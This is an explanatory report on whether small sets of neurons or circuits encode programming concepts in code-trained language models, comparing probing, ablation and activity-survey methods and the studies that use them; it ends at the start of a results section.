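# Whether small sets of neurons or circuits carry specific concepts in code-trained language models

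## What it means for a few neurons to carry a programming concept

Code-trained language models are transformer networks trained wholly or largely on program code, and many tools that complete, translate and explain software run on them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to know how these models handle programming concepts such as loops, imports, brackets, types and whole languages. One hypothesis is that a few neurons or connections handle each concept and do little else. If so, an engineer could find the part that handles loops and inspect, repair or disable it without disturbing the rest of the network.

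A two-line Python program is enough to show why the hypothesis is hard to pin down.

```python
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

Suppose a neuron changes its activity when a model reads a Python `for` loop. It might be responding to the three letters `for`, to the construct (a loop with a variable, a collection to run through and an indented body), or to the language, Python. Wilam (2026) points out in *CSP-Atlas* that the first two explanations predict identical behaviour on well-formed code. Their predictions differ only where the word appears without the loop, as in the string `"for sale"`. Wilam calls a prompt of this sort a checker prompt. Ruling out the language requires a different comparison, because a neuron for Python should be inactive on the same loop in Rust and active on a Python line such as `import math`.

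Python's parser identifies constructs by building a syntax tree. In this program's tree, the loop is one node, labelled `For`, with the variable, the collection and the body beneath it. The assignment and the addition on the second line also have nodes, although neither has a keyword. The concern that a neuron is reacting to a keyword's letters mostly disappears for constructs like these.

### The parts of the model

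The model first splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per word or symbol, and turns each into a vector of numbers. Li and Subramani (2026) describe the standard picture of what happens next in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The vector at each position is a running total called the residual stream. Every later component reads from it and adds its output back in. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of the first line can bring in the fact that the line began with `for`. MLP layers, which some papers call feed-forward layers, work on one position at a time.

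In models of the Llama family, as Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, write it, an MLP layer computes

y = (φ(xW₁) ⊗ xW₃) W₂

Here x is the layer's input vector. The matrices W₁ and W₃ each map it to a longer list of numbers, one per hidden unit, φ is a nonlinear function, ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W₂ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 14,336 hidden units per layer.

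After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The next token after `for price in prices` should be a colon, and an experimenter can measure the probability the model assigns to it.

Every component adds to the same running total, so any component can feed any later one. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the routes between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of that graph that produces one behaviour. Its nodes may be whole attention heads and MLP layers or single neurons, and that choice matters a good deal.

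### What the studies count as a neuron

Researchers use "neuron" to mean different things. A survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, uses it most broadly, for a single output dimension of any component. Studies of code models each use a narrower definition. Kargaran and colleagues take one entry of φ(xW₁), before the multiplication. Li and Subramani take one entry of the product, just before W₂. Wilam takes one coordinate of the output y. Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, use the coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, count units in the attention modules as well as the MLP layers.

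| Study | One "neuron" | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Kargaran and colleagues | hidden MLP unit, before the product | 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Li and Subramani | hidden MLP unit, after the product | 229,376 to 350,208, depending on the model |
| Wilam | coordinate of the MLP output | 16,384 in an 8-layer Python model |
| Sharma and colleagues | coordinate of the vector between layers | 9,984 (13 vectors of 768) |
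| Yin and colleagues | unit in an attention or MLP module | about 1.5 million in Llama 3.1 8B |

Percentages from different rows do not compare. Kargaran and colleagues select about 400 neurons for each programming language. In Llama 3.1 8B that is 0.09% of the hidden units. The same number of MLP output coordinates would be 0.3% of the 131,072 available, and against the 1.5 million of Yin and colleagues it would be under 0.03%. (The percentages that Yin and colleagues print imply a total nearer 1.37 million, so even one paper's denominator can take some working out.)

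Hidden units and output coordinates are also different kinds of unit, because each coordinate of y is a weighted sum over all the hidden units in its layer (14,336 in the Llama case). An output coordinate could therefore track loops perfectly even if thousands of hidden units each contributed only a little. Zeroing that coordinate removes a small part of each hidden unit's contribution to the output but leaves the units themselves in place. The definition of "active" also varies. Kargaran and colleagues count a neuron as active when its value is above zero, while Wilam counts it as active when its value is far enough from zero in either direction. Below, "neuron" means a hidden MLP unit unless a study defines it differently.

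### Languages, constructs and facts about programs

"Programming concept" covers at least three sorts of thing, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

A programming language is a property of a whole file and leaves many correlated traces, such as keywords, brackets and naming habits. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* that programming languages overlap in surface form far more than natural languages do, so a model may need several tokens to tell them apart.

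A construct is local, and the grammar lists every construct in advance. Wilam examines 43 Python node types. Constructs match the original hypothesis most closely, because it makes sense to ask whether each one has its own neurons.

Other concepts are facts about a particular program that a model has to work out from context. In the example, the second line is nested one level deep and `total` presumably holds a number, but the text states neither. A neuron for nesting depth would also have to represent how deep the line is, whereas a neuron for loops need only signal whether a loop is present.

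Mixing different kinds of concept can hide the neurons a study is looking for. Many languages have `for` loops, and Yin and colleagues warn that a method that sorts neurons by language can classify a neuron for such a shared construct as unspecialised. The method would then discard a neuron that carries the loop concept.

### Five claims and the experiments that bear on them

A researcher who says that 300 neurons carry the concept of a `for` loop could mean any of five things, and some need much more evidence than others.

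The weakest claim is that the concept can be decoded from the set. The researcher records the activity of the 300 neurons on code with and without loops, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the neurons' activity, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

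Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, to separate real constructs from checker prompts. The probes were 97.6 to 99.7% accurate at all 28 layers. But where Wilam's method had picked out fewer than about twenty neurons for a construct, switching those neurons off had no measurable effect. These results are compatible because the probes could use a whole layer, while the intervention changed only its strongest signals. An accurate probe is therefore weak evidence about any particular small set of neurons.

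The next sense is selective activity, meaning that the 300 neurons are active on loops and quiet on checker prompts and other constructs. An activity survey measures this directly, without a classifier, but shows only correlation. *CSP-Atlas* is such a survey, and Wilam acknowledges that some of the neurons it finds may be epiphenomenal, active alongside the computation without contributing to it.

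To claim that the set is necessary, the researcher has to intervene. Ablation fixes the activity of the chosen neurons at a substitute value and leaves the rest of the model running. If the model then stops producing the colon, the behaviour depended on those neurons. But ablating any 300 neurons may do some damage, so the researcher has to compare the result with ablating the same number of neurons chosen at random. Li and Subramani use random sets that match the chosen set in size and type of component, and count only the damage beyond what the random set causes.

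An ablation that has little or no effect is harder to interpret than one with a clear effect, because transformers contain backup components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes attention heads that take over when others are ablated, in one case making up for about 70% of the lost contribution. With that much compensation, the ablated component would look less than a third as important as it is.

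Specificity also requires that ablating a set leave other concepts largely intact, so ablating the loop set should break loops but largely spare imports. A circuit can be necessary for a task and still be far from specific to it. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, none of them about code, in five general language models, and found that the circuits mattered to nearly all the tasks. With whole heads and MLP layers as the units, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks under one extraction method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. Some papers use the word more loosely. Kumar and colleagues call a circuit specific when it beats random sets of the same size and shifts the output towards the intended language. That control is useful, but it doesn't test whether the circuit spares other concepts.

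Finally, a set is sufficient if the behaviour survives with that set alone. The demanding test is to ablate everything outside the set and check whether the model still produces the colon. Whether the set computes the colon as the whole model does is a further question, called faithfulness. A less demanding and more common test is patching. The researcher records the values of the 300 neurons on a prompt with a loop, copies them into a run on a prompt without one, and checks whether the model now behaves as if a loop were there. Patching can overstate what a set late in the network does. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a copied value already reflects the computation of every earlier layer in the run it came from, so restoring one late neuron may restore the behaviour even though that neuron could never have produced it alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*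 (2026) also objects to describing a patched set as "the mechanism", because other sets may work equally well.

Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate. If a model needs both neurons A and B to predict a colon, silencing either one breaks the prediction, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If either neuron is enough, silencing only A changes nothing, while restoring only A recovers the prediction. A researcher who runs only one kind of experiment will miss part of the circuit in one of these two cases.

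### Three ways to switch a neuron off

The tests of necessity, specificity and strict sufficiency all rely on ablation, and there is no neutral way to ablate a neuron. Li and Janson (2024) describe the three usual methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. If A(x) is a neuron's value on input x, zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resampling ablation replaces it with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random from that set.

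An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 just before the colon of a `for` loop and 4 elsewhere. The reference set is half loops and half other code, so the neuron's mean value is 5. The colon's score is twice the neuron's value minus 8, and the model writes a colon whenever the score is above 1. The neuron is then ablated on prompts that contain a loop.

| Ablation | Substitute value | Colon's score | Loops that keep their colon |
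|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 4 | all |
| zero | 0 | −8 | none |
| mean | 5 | 2 | all |
| resampling | 6 or 4, equally often | 4 or 0 | half |

One researcher reports that a neuron is indispensable, another that the same neuron is dispensable, and a third that it matters about half the time. Zero ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero, lowers the score by 12, although the score differs by only 4 between loop and no loop. The excess drop of 8 is unrelated to loops and occurs because the neuron's activation is never zero when the model runs normally.

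A neuron that outputs 5 on every input carries no information, but setting it to zero can still wreck the model's output because training fitted the later weights around that constant. Mean and resampling ablation leave the value at 5 and correctly show no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning as an activation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual intuition for why zeroing causes damage. Because all components share one residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant one can give relevant components in later layers inputs outside the range they received in training.

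Li and Janson call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the neuron conveyed about the input, and spoofing is the harm the substitute does by feeding later layers false or incoherent information. To estimate how much each contributes, they searched for the constant substitute that does the least damage and treated any harm beyond that as spoofing. They ran a standard test of grammar on GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. For the median head or MLP layer, the least-damaging constant caused 11.1% of the harm from zero ablation, 33.0% of the harm from mean ablation and 17.7% of the harm from resampling. By this estimate, the substitute caused most of the harm that the standard methods measured, and its share was largest with zero ablation.

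How unusual zero is depends on the model. In the 8-layer Python model of *CSP-Atlas*, which was trained with most connections held at zero, Wilam reports that most MLP output coordinates are exactly zero on any given input. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Wilam counted a coordinate as active when its size exceeded 0.5, and found that every coordinate that passed this threshold did so on all variations of the prompt, so those coordinates were never zero on those prompts. Wilam's ablations in that model still set coordinates to zero, which is a reason to rely more on their random controls than on the raw drops.

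The type of ablation sometimes determines the conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an apparent sign of specialisation that was statistically significant under resampling in every model tested, but under mean ablation in none. Under zero ablation, it changed direction in two of the models. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that switching the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Li and Subramani's conclusions, however, held when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means.

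Resampling reveals only what differs between the two inputs. If the substitute values come from `while` loops, the experiment will find what separates `for` from `while` but miss what they share, which might include most of the concept of a loop.

### Local and distributed coding

There are respectable reasons to expect either outcome.

On the local view, a concept has a few dedicated units. Code seems well suited to this because its grammar is finite and exact, its common constructs recur constantly in training data, and a loop tightly constrains what may come next. A unit that signals that a loop header needs a colon next would help the model predict the next token. Single neurons do sometimes appear this specific. Sharma and colleagues found one in a Python model whose five strongest triggers were the numbers 79, 104, 78, 118 and 99. Kumar and colleagues also cite work on natural language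 in which toggling a small set of neurons changed the language that a multilingual model wrote in.

The distributed view starts from the idea that a model may have use for far more features than it has neurons. It can hold them all by letting them share neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features have the activity patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. Multiplying the current activity by a feature's pattern, entry by entry, and adding the results gives that feature's score. When one feature is present, it scores 1 and the others each score −0.5, so a threshold can identify it as long as features seldom occur together.

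Neither neuron in this scheme is dedicated to a single feature. The first responds to all three, so zeroing it removes the first feature and lowers the other two to 0.75. Zeroing the second neuron instead leaves the first feature unchanged but lowers the other two to 0.25 each, making them indistinguishable. If thousands of neurons and features are mixed this way, no small set of neurons is necessary for loops alone. Real neurons do show this mixing. In CodeBERT, another code-trained model, Sharma and colleagues found a neuron whose activation is positive for numbers and negative for identifiers.

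The two views predict different results from the same experiments. If a concept is encoded locally, ablating a few hundred neurons should remove the model's ability to handle loops but leave imports intact, while ablating a random set of the same size should affect neither. If the encoding is distributed, small ablations should do little, and any ablation large enough to break loops should break other things too. Probing does little to distinguish the two views, because a probe can succeed under either. Sharma and colleagues found several different subsets of neurons that each matched the accuracy of the full set, as one would expect if the information is stored in many places.

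Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which each learn one concept, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination. A group may have ten members or ten thousand. A concept spread over every neuron in a layer may still correspond to a single direction in the space of activity, like each of the three arrows above. The concept would then be separable even though no small set of neurons carries it.

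A concept might also depend on only a few neurons in each example, but on different ones from example to example. Li and Subramani extracted a separate neuron-level circuit for every example of a task, and the neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical circuit. Ablating those recurring neurons still hurt the task far more than ablating the recurring neurons of other tasks did. If code behaves like this, a loop over a list and a loop over a range of numbers might each depend on a small set of neurons, with little overlap between the two sets.

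## Probes: which neurons predict a property of code

Decoding is the weakest of the five claims and the easiest to test, because the researcher only has to record the model's activity. Neuron-level research on code models started with decoding.

The simplest probe is linear. From the vector h that the researcher recorded at a token, it computes a score for a yes-or-no property, such as whether the token belongs to a loop header:

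s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and answers yes when s is above zero. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b. With six possible labels the probe has six rows of weights, and the label with the highest score wins.

Researchers rank the neurons by the absolute size of their probe weights, train a new probe on only the top k, and check whether the accuracy holds. If it does, those k neurons are enough for the probe to predict the property, though not necessarily enough for the model.

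A weight is also an imperfect measure of importance. If one neuron's values go up to 100 and another's only up to 1, the first needs a hundredth of the weight to have the same influence on the score. And if ten neurons always have identical values, a standard penalty on large weights makes training split the weight evenly among them. Each gets a tenth, so all ten may rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies.

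### Random labels as a control

A probe can reach high accuracy without using anything the model has learned about code. In Java, for example, `while` is always a keyword and `=` is always an equals sign, so if h encodes the current token's identity, the probe can memorize the label for each token.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to check whether a probe has memorised its labels. It gives each distinct word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so `while` might be labelled "number" and `total` "string". The language model can't have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

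Hewitt and Liang tried this on English part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the second probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe.

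*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points to a flaw in the control, which assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. One probe in the paper scored 74.5% on random labels, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it was selective. Hewitt and Liang's figures also cast doubt on the assumption. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels with ELMo's first layer but only about 65% with the second. The control score therefore also depends on how easily the word can be identified from the vector. This matters for code because word identity is the main alternative explanation for an apparent concept.

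### Discarding 95% of the coordinates

Sharma and colleagues applied these methods to code in a 2023 paper, revised in 2024, which they describe as the first neuron-level analysis of code models. They studied seven small transformers. Five were trained on code: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXCoder, and versions of CodeGPT for Java and Python. The other two, BERT and RoBERTa, were trained only on English. They count the coordinates of the vectors between layers as neurons, as Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) did when they ran the same kind of analysis on English tasks in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. The first of the 13 vectors comes from the embedding layer, before any attention or MLP computation.

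Sharma and colleagues used four tasks. Token tagging assigns a class to each Java token. The other three tasks are to decide whether a piece of code has a flaw (defect detection), whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), and whether a snippet answers a query (code search). For these three, they first fine-tuned the models on the task.

The random-label control revealed a problem with the first version of the tagging task. The CodeBERT probe scored 0.99 on real labels but also 0.77 on random ones. Sharma and colleagues then removed tokens with only one possible label, such as brackets and equals signs, and kept six classes: identifiers, keywords, strings, modifiers, types and numbers. Accuracy on random labels fell to 0.15, about chance for six classes, while accuracy on real labels fell only to 0.86. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, therefore rose from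 0.22 to 0.71.

The search for a small set of coordinates combined two main steps. First, correlation clustering measures the correlation r between every pair of coordinates over the dataset, treats 1 − |r| as the distance between them, groups close neighbours, and keeps one random member of each group. The second step ranks the remaining coordinates by probe weight. Clustering removes copies, at least those whose values rise and fall together. Ranking alone greatly reduces the number of coordinates on the filtered Java task.

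| Model | Trained on | Accuracy with all 9,984 | Coordinates kept | Accuracy with those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | code and English | 88.6% | 409 | 87.0% |
| GraphCodeBERT | code and English | 88.4% | 209 | 88.5% |
| UniXCoder | code and English | 84.0% | 29 | 83.5% |
| CodeGPT-Java | Java | 85.4% | 369 | 82.3% |
| CodeGPT-Python | Python | 80.3% | 49 | 80.1% |
| RoBERTa | English | 85.9% | 229 | 87.4% |
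| BERT | English | 74.6% | 49 | 79.3% |

When Sharma and colleagues also restricted CodeBERT to its embedding layer and first two layers, 299 coordinates reached 90.05%, better than the full set. Across all models and tasks, the combined procedure discarded 94 to 99.9% of the coordinates with little or no loss. Sharma and colleagues conclude that very few neurons are enough to encode the information these tasks require.

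The numbers are sound, but they are weak evidence about code concepts. The clearest reason is that BERT never trained on code, yet a probe tags Java tokens better with 49 of its coordinates than with all 9,984. Those coordinates may well respond to digits or quotation marks, which English text also contains, but they almost certainly didn't develop to process Java. The redundancy also appears on English tasks, where Dalvi and colleagues could discard at least 92% of the coordinates of BERT and XLNet, another English model.

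Reduced overfitting could also explain BERT's improvement. Sharma and colleagues trained the probe on 12,000 tokens, but with 9,984 coordinates and six classes it has almost 60,000 weights. Such a probe is likely to overfit, and discarding most of its inputs reduces that risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest noise in the full set of coordinates or spurious features in the reduced set.

Clustering is more informative because it groups coordinates without using the task's labels. In BERT, it left 116 coordinates, one picked at random from each group, and a probe on these reached 83.8%, higher than probes on the full set or on the 49 coordinates with the highest weights. If randomly picked representatives do this well, a set's high ranking gives no special reason to think the concept resides there. The results tables don't include a comparison with 49 or 409 coordinates drawn entirely at random,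 which would show how much the ranking adds.

For GraphCodeBERT, UniXCoder and CodeGPT-Python, probes on the embedding layer alone roughly matched or beat probes on all layers at Java tagging. In UniXCoder, a probe on the 768 embedding coordinates scored 94.5%, against 84.0% for one on all 9,984 coordinates. An embedding contains the token and its position but no information from the surrounding code, so the probe could succeed using the token's spelling. Filtering the task made memorisation much harder, but the remaining labels could still largely be predicted from the token's own form.

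The tasks about whole programs are even weaker evidence. In defect detection, a two-way task, the CodeBERT probe scored 64.0% with every coordinate and 64.2% with 79. RoBERTa's full probe scored 48.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Code search, also two-way, was worse, with full-set scores between 46.5% and 54.1%. Nine or 599 coordinates can easily match an accuracy that close to chance. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that even at 64%, the model may be using a shortcut. The small set would then carry the shortcut rather than the concept of a defect.

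### Probes limited to a few neurons

Another weakness of ranking neurons by weight is that a good probe can do well even on a badly ranked set, a point Sharma and colleagues take from Antverg and Belinkov. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* with sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons, where k can be as small as one. Choosing the best k neurons is hard because the number of combinations grows rapidly with k (10,000 neurons contain about 50 million pairs). For small k, they used an optimisation method that can prove its choice is the best one. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated.

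They applied this to seven general Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to more than 100 features, including the programming language of source files from GitHub. Pythia's training text contains code, but this report does not count these models as code-trained. The neurons are hidden MLP units, measured just after the nonlinearity.

For programming languages, the probe received each neuron's average activity over a whole sequence. This average doesn't show whether a neuron responds throughout the sequence or only to one common word of the language, so Gurnee and colleagues then recorded activity at every token. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they found a neuron in layer 6 that is active on the word `return` in Go but not in other programming languages. Since the word is the same in each language, the neuron can't be detecting the keyword alone.

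Gurnee and colleagues then tested neurons of this kind by ablation. They set a single neuron to zero on every token and measured how much the model's loss, or next-token prediction error, increased. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. They give exact figures for French but not for code. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller has 12,000, so the effect shrank about as much as the number of neurons grew. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but a neuron that matters in a tiny model may have a counterpart in a large one whose effect is barely measurable.

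The rise in loss on French is evidence that the model uses the neuron. The lack of damage on other text is weaker evidence than it seems, because the neuron is already near zero there and setting it to zero barely changes it. Selective activity therefore nearly guarantees a specific ablation effect. The test can't show whether the model also uses the neuron's inactivity as information.

A sparse probe can also make a neuron look more specialized than it is. For two-word phrases such as "prime factors", Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that separated the phrase almost perfectly from its near misses in the probing data. On a wider body of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of paper titles, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and most of the rest was section headings.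 A random sample of negative examples misses rare triggers, which is a strong reason to write those examples deliberately, as with checker prompts.

The best value of k is also hard to interpret. If no single neuron predicts loops but three together do, the three might share the loop concept in superposition, or one might respond to `for`, one to `while` and one to comprehensions. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these two cases can produce the same probe accuracy, and that researchers can distinguish them by checking whether the neurons are active on the same examples. They also found that sparsity can rise or fall with model size. Larger models represented programming languages with fewer neurons, but a large model may split a broad feature into several narrower ones, which would make the broad feature appear less sparse when probed.

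### The type of a variable

In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) looked for the parts of a model that carry a variable's type from its declaration to its name. Their abstract also mentions function scope, but they tested only types and left scope to future work.

North and colleagues studied three general models: Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. They searched for attention heads that, at a variable's name, attend most to the token for its type on every example in Python, Java and Go. All three models had such heads. Probes trained on the heads' activity in one language identified the type perfectly in that language.

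Further probes read the residual stream at the variable's name. In every model, they scored 1.00 in the language they were trained on and from 0.72 to 1.00 in the other two. That transfer is good evidence for a shared representation, since a probe that relied on how Python declarations look should fail on Go. But the probes had a hidden layer, the design that did poorly in Hewitt and Liang's control, and North and colleagues report no random-label test. All three languages also share names such as `int`, which makes the transfer easier.

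North and colleagues next set the selected heads to zero and ran the same probes again. In GPT-J, the Python probe's accuracy on Python fell from 1.00 to 0.30. The Java probe still scored 0.95 on Java and the Go probe 0.85 on Go, but both did much worse on other languages. The researchers suggest that the model may process all code as a kind of Python, but call for more investigation. Their caution is justified because they didn't compare these heads with random ones, and they measured the probes' accuracy, not the model's predictions. The experiment also covers only a few heads that move information between tokens, so it doesn't show how many neurons represent the type after the heads have moved it.

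### The role of a variable

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, October 2026) is more demanding because its concepts have no keyword or fixed syntax. The concepts are eleven variable roles from the psychology of programming. In `total = total + price`, `total` is a gatherer, which accumulates values from the data. In `i = i + 3`, `i` is a stepper, whose values are predictable from the start. Both lines contain an addition, so the role depends on what the program adds. Another role is the most-wanted holder, which keeps the best value so far.

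Vasson and colleagues used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to label variables in 126,926 files. For the main test, they paired 4,238 variables that have a given role with variables that lack it but match in language and kind of declaration. They probed five general-purpose models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

Vasson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to test whether a few units are enough to predict a variable's role. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the residual stream into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any one token, and then reconstructs the stream from that list. They compared linear probes on the full stream, on the reconstruction, on 64 features and on a single feature. The score for matched pairs is the probability that a variable with the role ranks above one without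 it, so 0.5 is chance. Each edited pair consists of a program with the role and a version edited to remove it. The ranges cover the five models.

| What the probe receives | Matched pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| full residual stream | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| 64 features | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| 1 feature | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

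One feature is clearly not enough, but on matched pairs, 64 features do almost as well as the complete reconstruction. In the Gemma models, those 64 come from a total of roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features. The autoencoder had already lost most of the information that the 64 features lack compared with the full stream.

This is a moderately compact code in terms of features, not neurons. The autoencoder computes each feature from the whole residual stream, so a single feature may draw on thousands of coordinates, and any number of neurons may contribute to them. The result is consistent with a concept that occupies a few directions but is spread over many neurons. Vasson and colleagues didn't test how many neurons a probe would need.

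Two controls tested whether surface features of the text could explain the probe results, a problem that undermines much of the earlier work. Giving the variables neutral names lowered the matched-pair score of the full-stream probes by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. A classifier that received only the characters of the preceding code ranked 75.0% of the edited pairs correctly. The full-stream probes scored higher than this classifier in every model, but the single features scored lower. Text patterns therefore explain much of what a single feature predicts.

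The probes' scores also depended heavily on where in the code they read the stream. At the variable's name in an assignment, the full-stream probes ranked edited pairs barely better than chance, because the model had not yet processed the expression that determines the variable's role. At the end of the statement, they scored 0.790 to 0.915. A survey that measures neurons only at the keyword or the name could therefore miss a concept.

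Although the full-stream probes ranked examples well, at thresholds fixed in advance they still assigned the role to 68 to 71% of the programs from which an edit had removed it. The automatic labels are also imperfect, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.68 against human labels on 660 variables.

Vasson and colleagues deleted single feature directions from three Gemma models while the models wrote programs. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the role vanished in 41 of 91 cases, but only 2 of those programs passed their tests. The larger models did little better, with 4 of 109 and 15 of 187. The rate of role changes with passing tests was not clearly different when they deleted random directions instead. The features predict roles, but the experiments don't show that the features can be used to control roles without breaking the program.

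### Deleting what the probe found

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that ablating a successful probe's direction, then checking whether the model's performance drops, does not establish whether the concept mattered to the model. Suppose a model stores the same fact y in two coordinates, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered activity recovers y perfectly from the second coordinate. Performance collapses if later layers use the first coordinate, even though y is still present, and stays the same if they use the second, even though the model needs y.

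Jiang found this pattern in small sequence models trained to track properties such as the depth of nested brackets. In one transformer, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe still scored 1.000. The drop measured the model's dependence on one format. The same doubt applies to the heads that North and colleagues ablated, because they tested their original probes on the altered activity and did not train new ones.

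A better test is to delete directions one at a time until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. Jiang did this in two pretrained models fine-tuned on state-tracking tasks. Deleting the probed directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. These models therefore depended on what the probes had decoded, including some representations that had seemed inert when only a single direction was ablated. The method can still miss information encoded nonlinearly.

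Silencing the top 49 or 409 neurons on a probe's list may therefore leave the concept intact in the others, as the interchangeable subsets of Sharma and colleagues suggest. Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where to intervene. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, a probe predicted the variable most accurately several layers after the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage.

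## Activity surveys across a whole grammar

In an activity survey, a researcher takes each construct in a grammar, runs a model on code that contains it, and records which neurons are active. The researcher can then see whether finding a small set of neurons for one construct is typical. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, May 2026) surveys a small Python model trained with few connections. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, July 2026) extends the survey to Rust and to two ordinary code models.

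### One construct from start to finish

For example, Wilam pairs the `for` loop with each of Python's builtins (the functions, types and exceptions that need no import, such as `list`, `range` and `ValueError`). For each pair, a script generates 50 short programs that apply the loop to that builtin and vary everything else. Variable names come from finance, biology, gaming, physics and e-commerce. About 40% of the programs put the loop at the top level of the file, 30% inside a function and 30% inside a class method, and some add unrelated code before or after it. Wilam discards programs that the model predicts badly.

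The model reads each program once and generates nothing. Wilam records the MLP output at each of the eight layers, but only at the last token, because only that position can attend to the whole program. This gives 2,048 coordinates per layer. A coordinate is active on a program if its absolute value exceeds a threshold ε, and active for the pair if it is active on at least a fraction C of the 50 programs.

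The next step keeps only the coordinates that are active in every pairing of the loop with a builtin, such as `list` or `range`. Wilam calls the resulting set, A, a universal circuit, though it is a list of coordinates without connections between them.

A coordinate in A might still be reacting to the word `for`, which is why the method needs checker prompts. Wilam writes about 50 for each keyword, of five kinds: the keyword appears in a string, a comment, a longer variable name, a dictionary key or a printed message. For `break`, examples are `x = 42 # break`, `breakdown_count = 5` and `{"break": True}`. A script confirms that each one is valid Python, contains the keyword as a token and lacks the construct. The coordinates that are active on at least a share C of the checker prompts form a second set, B. The result for each construct and layer is the concept fraction:

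concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

This is the share of A that is not in B. An invented example with four coordinates and three builtins shows how the counting works. Each entry is the number of programs, out of 50, on which the coordinate is active. C is 80%, so a coordinate must be active on at least 40 programs to count.

| Coordinate | Loops over lists | Loops over ranges | Loops over dictionaries | "for" as mere text | Label |
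|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 47 | shared |
| 2 | 49 | 50 | 46 | 2 | concept-only |
| 3 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 0 | dropped |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | concept-only |

A contains coordinates 1, 2 and 4. B contains only coordinate 1, so the concept fraction is 2/3.

The "concept-only" label is slightly too broad. A coordinate that is active on 39 of the 50 checker prompts misses B and counts as concept-only, even though it usually responds to the bare word.

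### Results in the sparse Python model

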